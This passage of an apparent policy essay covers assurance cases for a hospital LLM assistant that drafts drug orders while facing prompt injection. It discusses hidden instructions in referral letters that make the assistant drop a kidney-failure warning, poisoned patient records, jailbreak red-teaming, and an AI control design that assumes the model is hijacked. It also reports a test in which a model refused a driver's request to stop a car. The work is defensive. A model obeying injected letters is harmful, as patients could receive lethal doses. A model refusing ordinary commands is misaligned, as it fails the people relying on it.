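Real hospitals would have different system prompts, filters and software versions, so a letter that worked at one might fail at another. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of their cases to 54 templates, one of which appeared on more than 1,000 hosts, which is good evidence that people reuse injections. The text spreads easily, but it may not work everywhere. When hospitals share a model, the supplier can repair every copy at once, but only after someone notices the attack.

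A regulator could therefore reasonably allow a use at one hospital but refuse the same use across 200. A single hospital can't make that judgement, because it may not know how many others have bought the same model.

### Lives lost by refusing

Ruling out a use can also cause harm. If the assistant really would prevent 12 serious errors a year, refusing it means that some patients suffer those errors. The harm to them is as real as the harm from an attack, and there may be better evidence for it.

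But the hospital should compare the assistant with the best alternative. CISA and its partners advise operators to check first whether established technology would meet the need. If conventional dose-checking software would prevent nine of the 12 errors, the language model would prevent only three more. The hospital may also be able to keep much of the benefit by narrowing the assistant's task. HSE allows an activity with an intolerable risk to continue if the operator can modify it enough to make the risk tolerable.

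The objection is strongest where there is no good alternative. In a remote clinic without a doctor or pharmacist, refusing the model's order might leave a patient with no treatment. A small trial with a short list of drugs could be justified there even without an upper limit on attackers' success. The same design wouldn't be justified on those grounds in a city hospital with pharmacists on every shift.

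### Advice that becomes a decision

A supplier could try to avoid exclusion by calling the assistant advisory. The agencies' sentence about safety decisions seems to allow this, because a tool that only makes recommendations doesn't formally decide anything. But people often accept wrong advice from a computer, and CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI may overlook critical safety information that the AI missed.

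A hospital should ask what would happen if the reader believed the model's output. If a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy and the doctor prescribes from it, the summary has contributed to the decision as much as a draft order would have. The doctor is an independent safeguard only if she has time to check information that an attacker couldn't change, and does so. Labelling the summary "for information only" doesn't give her that information or the time to check it.

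This still allows some advice. If someone hijacks an assistant that suggests extra questions for the pharmacist to ask, it can waste her time but does little harm as long as she still carries out her normal checks.

### Five uses in the hospital

| Use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the pharmacy's own leaflets in plainer language | Acceptable | Outsiders can't reach the input, and a pharmacist checks each leaflet before anyone prints it |
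| Sorting referral letters by department | Acceptable with a check | A clinician opens every letter the same day, so a wrong label causes only a short delay |
| Drafting orders to continue current drugs | Acceptable with fixed limits | Ordinary code compares each order with the hospital's record and sends any change or omission to a pharmacist |
| Drafting orders for new high-risk drugs from a referral letter | Excluded as first designed | A wrong opioid order at a normal rate can kill, and the pharmacist may miss it |
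| Sending orders straight to pumps, or changing pump limits | Excluded | Nobody checks a plausible wrong order, and a model that can edit the limits can remove the last safeguard |

These verdicts are more permissive than the six agencies' guidance on agents. Read strictly, the guidance would exclude anything involving medication, and probably sorting letters too, since the letters contain sensitive patient data. A broad rule makes sense for the agencies because they write for every kind of organisation. A hospital that departs from it should be able to explain which safeguard justifies the exception. For continued drugs, that safeguard is a comparison with a record that the letter can't change.

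Sorting is acceptable only because of the daily check. If the hospital later decided that clinicians only had to open the letters marked urgent, an attacker could hide a letter about a suspected stroke by getting it marked non-urgent, and sorting would have to move to the excluded group.

The verdict on new high-risk drugs is the least clear-cut. The hospital could ask the pharmacist to check the diagnosis with the referring clinic, using a phone number from the hospital's own directory, and to choose a drug and dose before she sees the draft. If tests with planted errors then showed that she caught nearly all the wrong orders, she would count as an independent safeguard, and the hospital would have grounds to change the verdict.

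## Building an assurance case that expects successful attacks

The hospital could reasonably let its assistant draft orders to continue a patient's current drugs, because ordinary code compares each order with the hospital's own record. A regulator would want that reasoning set out in an assurance case, with evidence for each step. The case needs to hold even after somebody writes a letter that successfully attacks the model, so it can't depend on the model resisting attack.

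### Claims, evidence and reasons to doubt

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a statement the case uses without proof. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these parts.

Suppose the hospital claims that no pump will exceed the maximum rate in the pharmacy's table. As evidence, it cites a test in which an engineer ordered every drug at rates just below and just above its maximum. It argues that the pump applies the same comparison to every order, so a limit that worked in the test will also work on an order from a hijacked model. It assumes that the barcode on each bag names the right drug. A reviewer points out that technicians can switch the limit off during maintenance.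 The hospital has to show that this defeater is mistaken, change the pump or the procedure, or admit that the claim is weaker than it looked.

A hospital could complete a compliance checklist, confirming that it has items such as an input filter and an activity log, without anyone explaining how a filter keeps a wrong dose away from a patient. A safety case has to give that explanation. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. Regulators set the goals and left operators to choose and justify the means, partly because detailed rules can fall behind in an industry that changes quickly.

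A checklist costs less than a safety case, and two auditors are more likely to agree on the result. But a safety case can also rely on a checklist without making this obvious. One type of argument that Lee and colleagues list is roughly that a system follows its developer's safety framework, and that no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The conclusion depends on the second claim, and nobody has a framework that would justify that claim for prompt injection.

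### Two claims about one assistant

The hospital could put either of these claims at the top of its case:

> The model resists attack.

> Harm to patients stays tolerable when an attacker with budget B has compromised the model.

Let M(x) be the draft that the model writes after reading letter x, and let H(y) be the harm that follows when the rest of the hospital handles draft y. The claims then become:

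First claim: for every letter x, M(x) is a safe draft

Second claim: for every draft y, H(y) is tolerable

A single new attack refutes the first claim, because it is a letter x for which M(x) is unsafe. The second claim already covers the worst draft the model could write, whatever letter produces it, so a new way of obtaining that draft doesn't refute it. Only a draft that gets past the other safeguards and does intolerable harm would. When a new attack appears, the hospital should therefore look at what the attacker got the whole system to do.

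The second claim is also much easier to test, because a draft contains only a drug code, a dose and a rate. Testers can type bad drafts straight into the ordering software without fooling the model first.

Even when the case assumes that the attacker controls the model, the budget still limits everything else he can do. Zhou and colleagues sort attackers by their access, and treat someone who controls documents the model reads as a different attacker from a user, a supplier of training data or the company that runs the model. The hospital's B could describe an outsider who can send 50 letters but has no staff login and no access to the hospital network. It no longer needs to limit the hours he spends hijacking the model, because the case already assumes he succeeds.

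Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish intrinsic claims, which depend on how the model behaves, from control-based claims, which depend on what the surrounding design allows. They count refusal by a separate filter as control-based. This classification is reasonable for accidents but misleading for attacks, because an attacker's text may defeat a filter as easily as it defeats the model. It is more useful for the hospital to ask whether the wording of a letter can affect the control.

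### The hospital's claim tree

The case covers only orders to continue drugs the patient already takes. In this version of the system, the assistant reads the referral letter and drafts an order for each of these drugs. Software releases a draft if it matches the hospital's record. Otherwise, a pharmacist writes the order.

| Node | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harm to patients stays tolerable when an attacker with budget B has compromised the model | The nodes below |
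| 1 | The assistant can affect treatment only by drafting orders | A list of its permissions, and testers who use its credentials to try everything else |
| 2 | A compromised draft cannot cause a harmful infusion | Nodes 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 2.1 | Ordinary code releases only drafts that match the record, and reports any missing drug | Code inspection, and tests with wrong, duplicate and malformed drafts |
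| 2.2 | Nobody can alter the record by writing a letter | A trace of every route by which text enters the record |
| 2.3 | When a draft doesn't match, a pharmacist writes the order without seeing the draft | Inspection of her screen, and planted errors |
| 3 | No pump exceeds the maximum rate for its drug | Tests on either side of each limit, and the pump's reliability figures |
| 4 | An attacker cannot delay urgent treatment by spoiling drafts | Unannounced drills with the assistant switched off |
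| 5 | The tree describes the system now in use | Version records for software, permissions and limits |
| A | The attacker has budget B (assumption) | A yearly review of who might attack the hospital and how |

Under node 1, a hijacked model can affect a patient only through its drafts. Node 2 covers wrong drafts, node 3 limits the damage if the comparison code has a bug, and node 4 covers useless drafts. None of the nodes relies on filters or the model's training. The hospital may still want both, because fewer wrong or useless drafts mean less work for the pharmacist.

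Node 2.3 keeps the draft away from her because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion. A forged letter could still fool her, as it could have before the hospital bought the assistant.

A drawback of the tree is that a pharmacist has to write all the orders for a patient who is new to the hospital, because that patient has no record to compare with. The case is easier to defend than one for the original assistant partly because this assistant does less.

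### Three defeaters

A draft can match the record and still be wrong. Suppose the letter reports that a patient's kidneys are failing, and a hidden instruction makes the assistant ignore this. The assistant drafts the usual dose of a drug that the kidneys normally clear, the software finds that the draft matches the record exactly, and the drug builds up in the patient's body. This defeats node 2 as written. The hospital can repair the node by adding node 2.4, which requires a pharmacist to read the letter before the software releases any drug on a high-risk list, even if the draft matches the record. The evidence would be the pharmacist's success rate on planted letters containing this kind of news. For drugs not on the list, the hospital has to concede that some patients may stay on an unsuitable dose until their next routine review, and argue that this harm is tolerable.

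The second defeater is that the record may contain the attacker's dose. If a clerk copies the drug list from each letter into the record when a patient arrives, the software will check the attacker's dose against a copy of it. The hospital can answer this by comparing drafts only with what its own pharmacy has dispensed. To check that nothing from the letters reaches the dispensing records, it could send itself letters that contain an invented drug name and later search those records for the name.

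Thirdly, nobody knows what resources an attacker will use. The hospital should concede that it cannot show from published attacks that B is large enough, but it can work out which nodes would fail if B were too small. With 5,000 letters instead of 50, an attacker might spoil so many drafts that staff fell days behind, which would break node 4. An attacker with a stolen staff login might be able to edit the record, which would break node 2.2. Poisoning the model's training data would gain an attacker little, because the case already assumes that an attacker controls what the model writes.

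Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, draw defeaters in the tree as counter-claims, next to the claims they threaten. They assume some attacks will succeed and judge a case by how well the system handles them. One of their example trees has a filter that blocks text the model finds statistically surprising, and a counter-claim for the filter's weaknesses. They suggest that an application developer who can see a pattern in the attacks but can't retrain the model restrict inputs until a better solution exists. Their safeguards are mostly filters of a kind that adaptive attacks have since beaten, but their way of recording doubts would suit the hospital's tree.

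### From red-team hours to estimated harm

The most detailed published example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), concerns a different danger. A hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a user cause large-scale harm, and must show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and payments to people who report jailbreaks.

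Experts first write a set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. Because real bans would keep interrupting the test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. The developer bases the size of the penalty on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

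The next step turns time into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The red-team results enter by delaying success:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. If evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later than without safeguards.

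For example, suppose an attack needs 60 requests, an attacker makes two a day, and 10% of attackers who complete all 60 succeed. Without safeguards, the requests take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 45 days, they take 75. If 40% of attackers would keep going for 30 days but only 5% for 75, the safeguards reduce the share of attempts that succeed from 4% to 0.5%. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without any AI assistant to find the risk the assistant adds.

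Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that any errors overstate the risk. They want testers who are more skilled than the novices, earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. But expert judgement is the only evidence they list for the assumptions and estimates in their risk calculation, which they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

The assurance case also covers what happens if the safeguards fail. In a simulation with example figures, the risk passes the threshold three months after a jailbreak appears that defeats all of them. The developer has promised to respond within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant. The case therefore still holds after a successful attack, provided the developer notices the jailbreak in time.

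The hospital could copy the stated budget, the well-motivated testers and the deadline. It can't use the calculation, because its attacker needs one successful letter rather than dozens of answers, and an infused drug may do harm within minutes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave fast-acting threats as an open problem. The safeguards would also work poorly for the hospital, because it can't ban a stranger who writes under a new name each time.

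### Cases that leave the attacker for later

Other published work starts from accidents and covers attackers much less. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals to let language models control vehicles. Its safety argument covers one hazardous event, delayed steering, which could happen because the model responds too slowly or doesn't do what the driver wants.

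Talk2Drive is an open-source system in which software transcribes the driver's speech, a language model chooses a command, and a script carries it out. In a simulated test, four models each received 30 spoken commands. GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds from speech to command, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 86 metres. The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds.

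Some of the errors had nothing to do with speed. When a tester asked the car to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request. Training a model to refuse may protect a chatbot from misuse, but here the refusal was dangerous. In another run, the tester asked the car to slow down and move right, but the transcript came out blank and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. A fixed rule that the car does nothing without a transcript would have prevented the lane change, whatever the cause of the blank.

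The test can't show how often such errors happen, because it used only 30 commands and its comparison rules were odd, since they mapped a request to speed up to a lane change. Feakins and colleagues wanted only to show that such failures are possible. Their diagram marks several claims as incomplete, including one about monitoring the model, so a reader can see that the argument doesn't yet support putting the system in a car. A regulator would learn more from this than from a finished diagram based on weak evidence. But the researchers mention prompt injection only as a further risk for later work, although anyone whose voice reaches the car's microphone can put words into the prompt.

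Habli and colleagues propose BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded), a structure for an assurance case covering an entire system. An ethical argument at the top covers who benefits and who bears the risk. Below it are a system argument, which covers hazards inside and outside the intended conditions of use, and arguments for each AI model. One of their examples shows how a measurement can support a claim about a specific hazard. A model that recommended drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made sudden large dose changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the developers changed its training to penalise such changes, the figure fell to 8%. However, the cases came from ordinary treatment, where nobody was trying to provoke these changes.

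Another of their examples applies directly to the hospital's pumps. Hospital procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse starts an infusion in intensive care, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic order first would remove this flexibility. It would also help an attacker, who could delay treatment by spoiling drafts. Node 4 should therefore include a drill in which a nurse starts an urgent infusion without an electronic order.

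The BIG argument treats attacks mainly as evidence about the general-purpose model. Habli and colleagues cite government tests in which jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help with harmful requests, and conclude that safeguards in the model can be only one control among several. They want closer links between safety and security work, but their structure doesn't require whoever writes the assurance case to state an attacker's budget, so a hospital using it would have to add that requirement.

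The template framework by Lee and colleagues draws on a review of 112 studies and offers reusable patterns for common problems. It covers attacks mainly through red-team tests. The worked example is a government trial in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score bids for public contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, a person and the model were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. If those percentages are shares of bids, the difference is less than half a bid. Lee and colleagues conclude that the agency can safely adopt the system.

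The larger problem is that bidders write the documents the model reads and have money at stake. The reported results measure consistency, fairness and the quality of the model's reasons, but not what happens when a bid contains hidden instructions. A single successful injection could refute the top claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, and the remaining human reviewer would be the only safeguard.

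### When the case stops being valid

An assurance case describes a system at a particular time, and each node should list the changes that would put it in doubt.

| Event | Nodes in doubt | What the hospital re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | 4, if more drafts fail to match | How many past letters now produce a mismatch |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Usually none, but 1 if an agent did something unexpected | Whether the assistant's credentials allow the same action |
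| The hospital adds a tool, such as messages to nurses | 1, and therefore 0 | The hazard analysis and all permissions, before anyone switches the tool on |
| New software manages patient records | 2.1 and 2.2 | The comparison code and every route into the record |
| The pharmacy changes a maximum rate | 3 | That drug, on either side of the new limit |

If the hospital had claimed that the model resists attack, either of the first two events would have invalidated the whole case. A new tool is the most serious change for the tree because a hijacked assistant that can message nurses can reach them without getting a draft past the comparison code.

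Developers release models far more often than a committee can rewrite a safety case, so researchers have proposed using software to update the case continuously. Lee and colleagues describe work by Cârlan and co-authors that ties claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. The hospital could track the share of drafts that don't match the record. If that share rose from 8% to 20% overnight, the software could mark node 4 as doubtful and alert someone. Lee and colleagues caution that continuous data can overwhelm the people who assess it, and that common standards for such cases don't exist yet.

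Their own pattern for updates is to check whether a new version does significantly worse than the old one on safety tests. This works for ordinary mistakes but is weak against attackers, because two versions can do equally well against known attacks even when one is far more vulnerable to a new attack.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, goes further by automating the release decision. Each piece of evidence becomes a small machine-readable record of a property, a measurement and the test conditions. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever a file changes, ties the record to one exact version of a model or dataset. Software combines the records and blocks any release that breaks the organisation's policy, for instance if a score for resisting jailbreaks is 0.95 or lower.

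The rules for combining evidence need care. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the pair gets the lower score as a cautious estimate. But if the first model fails on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%, they disagree on 60% of inputs, and a vote between two models can't settle those. The hash has a more basic limitation, which is that it tracks changes to the model and not new attacks, so the record would still show 0.95 after a new attack appeared.

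The hospital may not be able to use a hash, because it reaches the model over the internet and never holds the file. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers can update a model without notice, and Zhou and colleagues add that customers who buy through a reseller can't verify which model they are getting without extra mechanisms. A case that relied on version 4.2 resisting attack could become invalid without anyone at the hospital knowing. The hospital's tree is less exposed to unannounced updates because it contains no claim about how the model behaves. Such an update would show up, if at all, as a change in the number of mismatches.

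### Cases that convince their own authors

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed from the start that it was safe. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety.

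Attacks probably make the bias worse. An accident may publicly expose a false claim, but an attacker who has found a letter that works has a strong reason to keep it secret. The hospital could go a year without noticing an attack and treat that as support for its assurance case.

One reply is to use independent reviewers, since reviewers paid by the supplier have reasons to be lenient. The conditions that Clymer and colleagues set for red teams would also suit reviewers, who should have no stake in the product and should earn more when they find a serious flaw.

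Listing defeaters explicitly also helps, because it makes a claim without any easy to notice. But the people writing the case can choose objections they already know how to answer. The hospital's own three defeaters would deserve more trust if a pharmacist who opposed the project had written them.

In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, people writing an assurance case record each defeater and how they resolved it. They also judge each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By this measure, the 3,000 clean letters are very weak evidence, because a clean result would have been almost as likely if the assistant obeyed every hostile letter as if it obeyed none. A test in which the ordering software rejects thousands of deliberately wrong drafts is much stronger evidence, because software that didn't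 compare drafts with the record would almost certainly have released some of them.

These replies don't address a broader complaint. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that critics including Leveson have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate. Organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. The hospital could at least test its own review by planting errors, as it does to test its pharmacists. For example, it could remove node 2.4 from the tree, give the reviewer the rest, and see whether she asks about the patient whose kidneys are failing.

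## What safety and security standards require, and what they would have to change

A regulator will compare the hospital's assurance case with published standards. The hospital concedes in it that an attacker may control what the model writes. Europe's main AI security instruments require protection in proportion to the risk and contain no rule that a model must resist every attack, which the case would fail. The hospital's bigger problem is that safety standards mostly cover accidental failures, and security standards contain little about how a hijacked part could harm a patient.

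### Neural networks under IEC 61508

Engineers who follow Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, write down what a safety function must do, then trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ladkin, 2025) counts more than 50 documentation requirements for conforming code. A neural network consists of billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs were good enough, so engineers cannot trace a particular requirement to a line of code that somebody wrote to meet it.

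Ladkin wrote on a mailing list that nobody he knows who is working on the standard's third edition sees any way for a deep neural network to meet Part 3. This isn't a committee decision, but these people would probably be among the first to hear of a way. He also thinks that code written by a language model would fail the requirements.

If he is right, nobody could use a language model as a chemical plant's emergency shut-off and claim to meet Part 3. IEC 61508 doesn't directly govern the hospital's pump, because medical devices have their own standards, but the pump's dose limit does the same kind of job as the shut-off.

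ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (technical report TR 5469, 2024) explains that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. It covers using AI inside a safety function, putting a conventional safety function around equipment that AI controls, and using AI as a design tool. The pump limit is an example of the second.

The report grades each use by its final effect on the system. These grades are called usage levels.

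| Usage level | Role of the AI | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make its decisions | A model decides when a pump must stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions | A model looks for signs of a worn pump sensor |
| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the system | A model helps an engineer write the code for the dose limit |
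| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The assistant drafts orders that the pump then checks |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it | A model rewrites the pharmacy's leaflets |

The assistant probably belongs at level C, because an attacker who hijacks it could send the pump an excessive order every day instead of once a year. Better separation could move it towards level D, for example if the ordering software rejected excessive orders before they reached the pump.

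The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. They can't do this for class II, but they can identify the properties the component needs and use known methods to show that it has them. For class III, no adequate set of methods exists. A language model that reads strangers' letters would almost certainly be in class III, because it would need to resist hostile text and nobody can show that it does. That classification would rule the model out at level A1 but would matter much less at level D.

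ISO and IEC are preparing a fuller series, TS 22440. Ladkin expects it to explain how engineers may use "encapsulated" neural networks in critical systems, which presumably means networks surrounded by conventional safeguards. The series was still in draft in 2026, and comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April. The scope of the guidance in Part 2, given in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers the same three uses as the earlier report. On attacks, the scope includes only "general considerations" of how security threats can affect safety. The hospital would need much more than that, because any stranger could influence the assistant through a referral letter.

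ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI to existing vehicle safety standards. A language model that chose a car's lane changes would count as an AI element, and its developer would have to argue that the car was acceptably safe with the model in it. The document is still being developed, and *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO/IEC/ITU, 2026) lists proposals from February for a Part 1 on concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements.

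Aviation bodies in Europe and America are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It concentrates on models whose training ends before the aircraft enters service. A language model with fixed parameters might meet that condition, but a hosted model that its supplier can change at any time would not. The developer would also have to describe the inputs the model will receive and show that the training and test data cover them, which is feasible for pictures of runways but much harder for free text written by strangers.

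### Grading the attacker

IEC 62443, the security standard for industrial control systems, defines four levels of protection by the attacker they are meant to stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident | A clerk pastes the wrong document into the assistant |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills | A patient copies a published injection into a letter |
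| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of such systems | An extortionist rehearses on the same model for a month |
| 4 | An attacker with sophisticated means, extensive resources and strong motivation | A state-funded team trains its own attacking model |

An organisation picks a target level for each part of its network, then chooses equipment and controls to reach it. The requirements cover logins, encryption, the flow of data between zones and similar matters. A hostile letter could get past all these controls, because the hospital wants letters to reach the assistant. The standard also requires input validation, which works well for an order containing a drug code and a rate, but nobody knows how to do it reliably for a page of medical prose. The hospital could therefore meet every requirement for level 3 and still have an assistant that follows instructions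 from an attacker whom level 2 is meant to stop.

ISO/SAE 21434, for road vehicles, includes methods for rating how feasible an attack is. One is based on the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. A hostile letter rates as highly feasible on at least the last two, because anyone can post one at any time and an ordinary laptop is enough to write it.

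The time and expertise an attack needs can drop overnight if someone publishes a working example, so a feasibility rating needs a date, and someone has to watch for new attacks. Car makers face the same problem when someone publishes a way to unlock one of their car models.

### Elimination or proportionate control

The wording of the main laws and AI standards shows how much resistance to attack they require.

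| Instrument | Key wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(1) | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | A level that suits the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Proportionate technical measures |
| Draft European standard prEN 18282 | "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks" | Proportionate mitigation, backed by evidence |
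| European standard EN 304 223 | "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" | Resistance, though a later provision accepts remaining risk |
| US device law, section 524B | "reasonable assurance" | Processes that keep devices secure, and patches |

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. An instruction hidden in a letter is such an input, although the paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection.

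The paragraph may not cover every attack. A nurse who jailbreaks the assistant is an authorised user, so she may not count as an unauthorised third party. A forged letter that gives a false weight contains no instruction, and the assistant would be using the letter as intended, so the attack may not exploit any vulnerability in the system. The hospital should cover both attacks in its general risk analysis, however lawyers read the paragraph.

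Article 15 of the Act also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, so testing its cybersecurity once isn't enough. The European Commission's *Article 15* says in a non-binding summary that the instructions for use should include accuracy levels and metrics. Article 13 requires those instructions to also include the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested. A provider could state the attacker budget there, though a lenient reader might accept "tested against common attacks".

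CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the draft standard meant to turn paragraph 5 into detailed requirements. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a clause on threats to generative models. It states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative, provided the technical documentation justifies the choice.

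CEN and CENELEC's draft defines a "control" as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack, so a provider could count a safeguard that works after the model has been hijacked. The comparison with the hospital's record seems to qualify as a control. The pump limit might not, because the draft covers only AI-specific security, and an assessor could treat the limit as part of a separate device.

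If the hospital were in the EU, it would have time to settle this. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the 2026 Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that drafts medication orders would probably be medical device software, so the later date would apply. CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

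ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, EN 304 223, which succeeded the specification TS 104 223 in December 2025. It requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand attacks. It does not demand immunity, since ETSI also recognises that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls, and lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls.

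The two provisions are consistent if "system" includes the safeguards around the model. If a hospital's pump blocks an overdose, the system has withstood the attack, even though the model followed the instructions in the letter. If an assessor takes "system" to mean only the software that produces the draft, no supplier can honestly claim to meet the requirement in full.

US law has a similar standard for medical devices that can connect to the internet. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale how it will find and deal with vulnerabilities. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also list the device's software components and supply patches, quickly when a vulnerability is critical. These duties clearly cover a connected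 infusion pump. Because they extend to related systems, they may also require the pump's maker to consider an assistant that sends orders to the pump.

### American guidance on agents

In early 2026, NIST's AI centre asked companies and researchers about threats to AI agents, including indirect prompt injection, and about ways to constrain and monitor what an agent can access (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). It planned to use the answers in voluntary guidelines. In February, NIST launched a standards programme that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

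On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train or test agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. This excludes actions that result from prompt injection, which count as instructed because an adversary directed them.

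This distinction makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its agent departs from its mandate without outside influence. In a hospital, staff may not know for days whether a wrong infusion order came from a hidden instruction or from the model's own error, and they have to stop the infusion either way. The hospital's incident plan should therefore address the harm first and investigate the cause later. Several of the practices would still help, including minimal access rights, rapid shutdown and, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports, confirming containment before agents resume work.

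NIST also plans to update its general incident guidance, SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part may cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and another may cover misuse, malfunction and other harmful actions. A hijacked drug order could fall under both. Participants in the workshop that informed the plan warned that a technically secure system can still cause harm, and that automated attacks may unfold too quickly for people to respond. They also wanted suppliers' responsibilities to be clear, which matters to a hospital that rents its model from one company and buys the surrounding software from another.

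Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the October practices leave victims exposed. He works in the security industry and may gain from stricter rules, but the document is indeed written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, rather than for those harmed by somebody else's agent, such as a hospital.

### Certification against patching

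Safety assessors approve a particular version of a system, and if someone changes it, earlier test results may no longer apply. ISO/IEC's report makes this point about AI models that keep improving, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Security specialists, however, want systems updated, because an old version keeps any weakness that attackers have learned about.

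Suppose somebody publishes a letter on 1 March that hijacks version 4.2 of the assistant. The supplier releases version 4.3 on 5 March, but the assessor needs until 1 September to approve it. Until then, the hospital can keep running version 4.2, which anyone can attack by copying the letter, or install version 4.3, which nobody has assessed. It can also switch the assistant off, if it still has enough pharmacists to manage without it.

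Regulators have partial solutions. The FDA, for example, can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This works best for predictable changes, such as retraining a model on more scans. A manufacturer can't describe the fix for an attack that doesn't exist yet, but its plan could specify the tests any fix must pass.

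A more thorough solution is to certify only the safeguards, not the model. The hospital already does this in its own assurance case, so it could install version 4.3 on 5 March after replaying past letters to count the mismatches.

The conflict remains, because the pump and the comparison software also need patches. But they change less often, and an engineer can retest every drug's limit after each change, perhaps overnight.

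### Attack as someone else's subject

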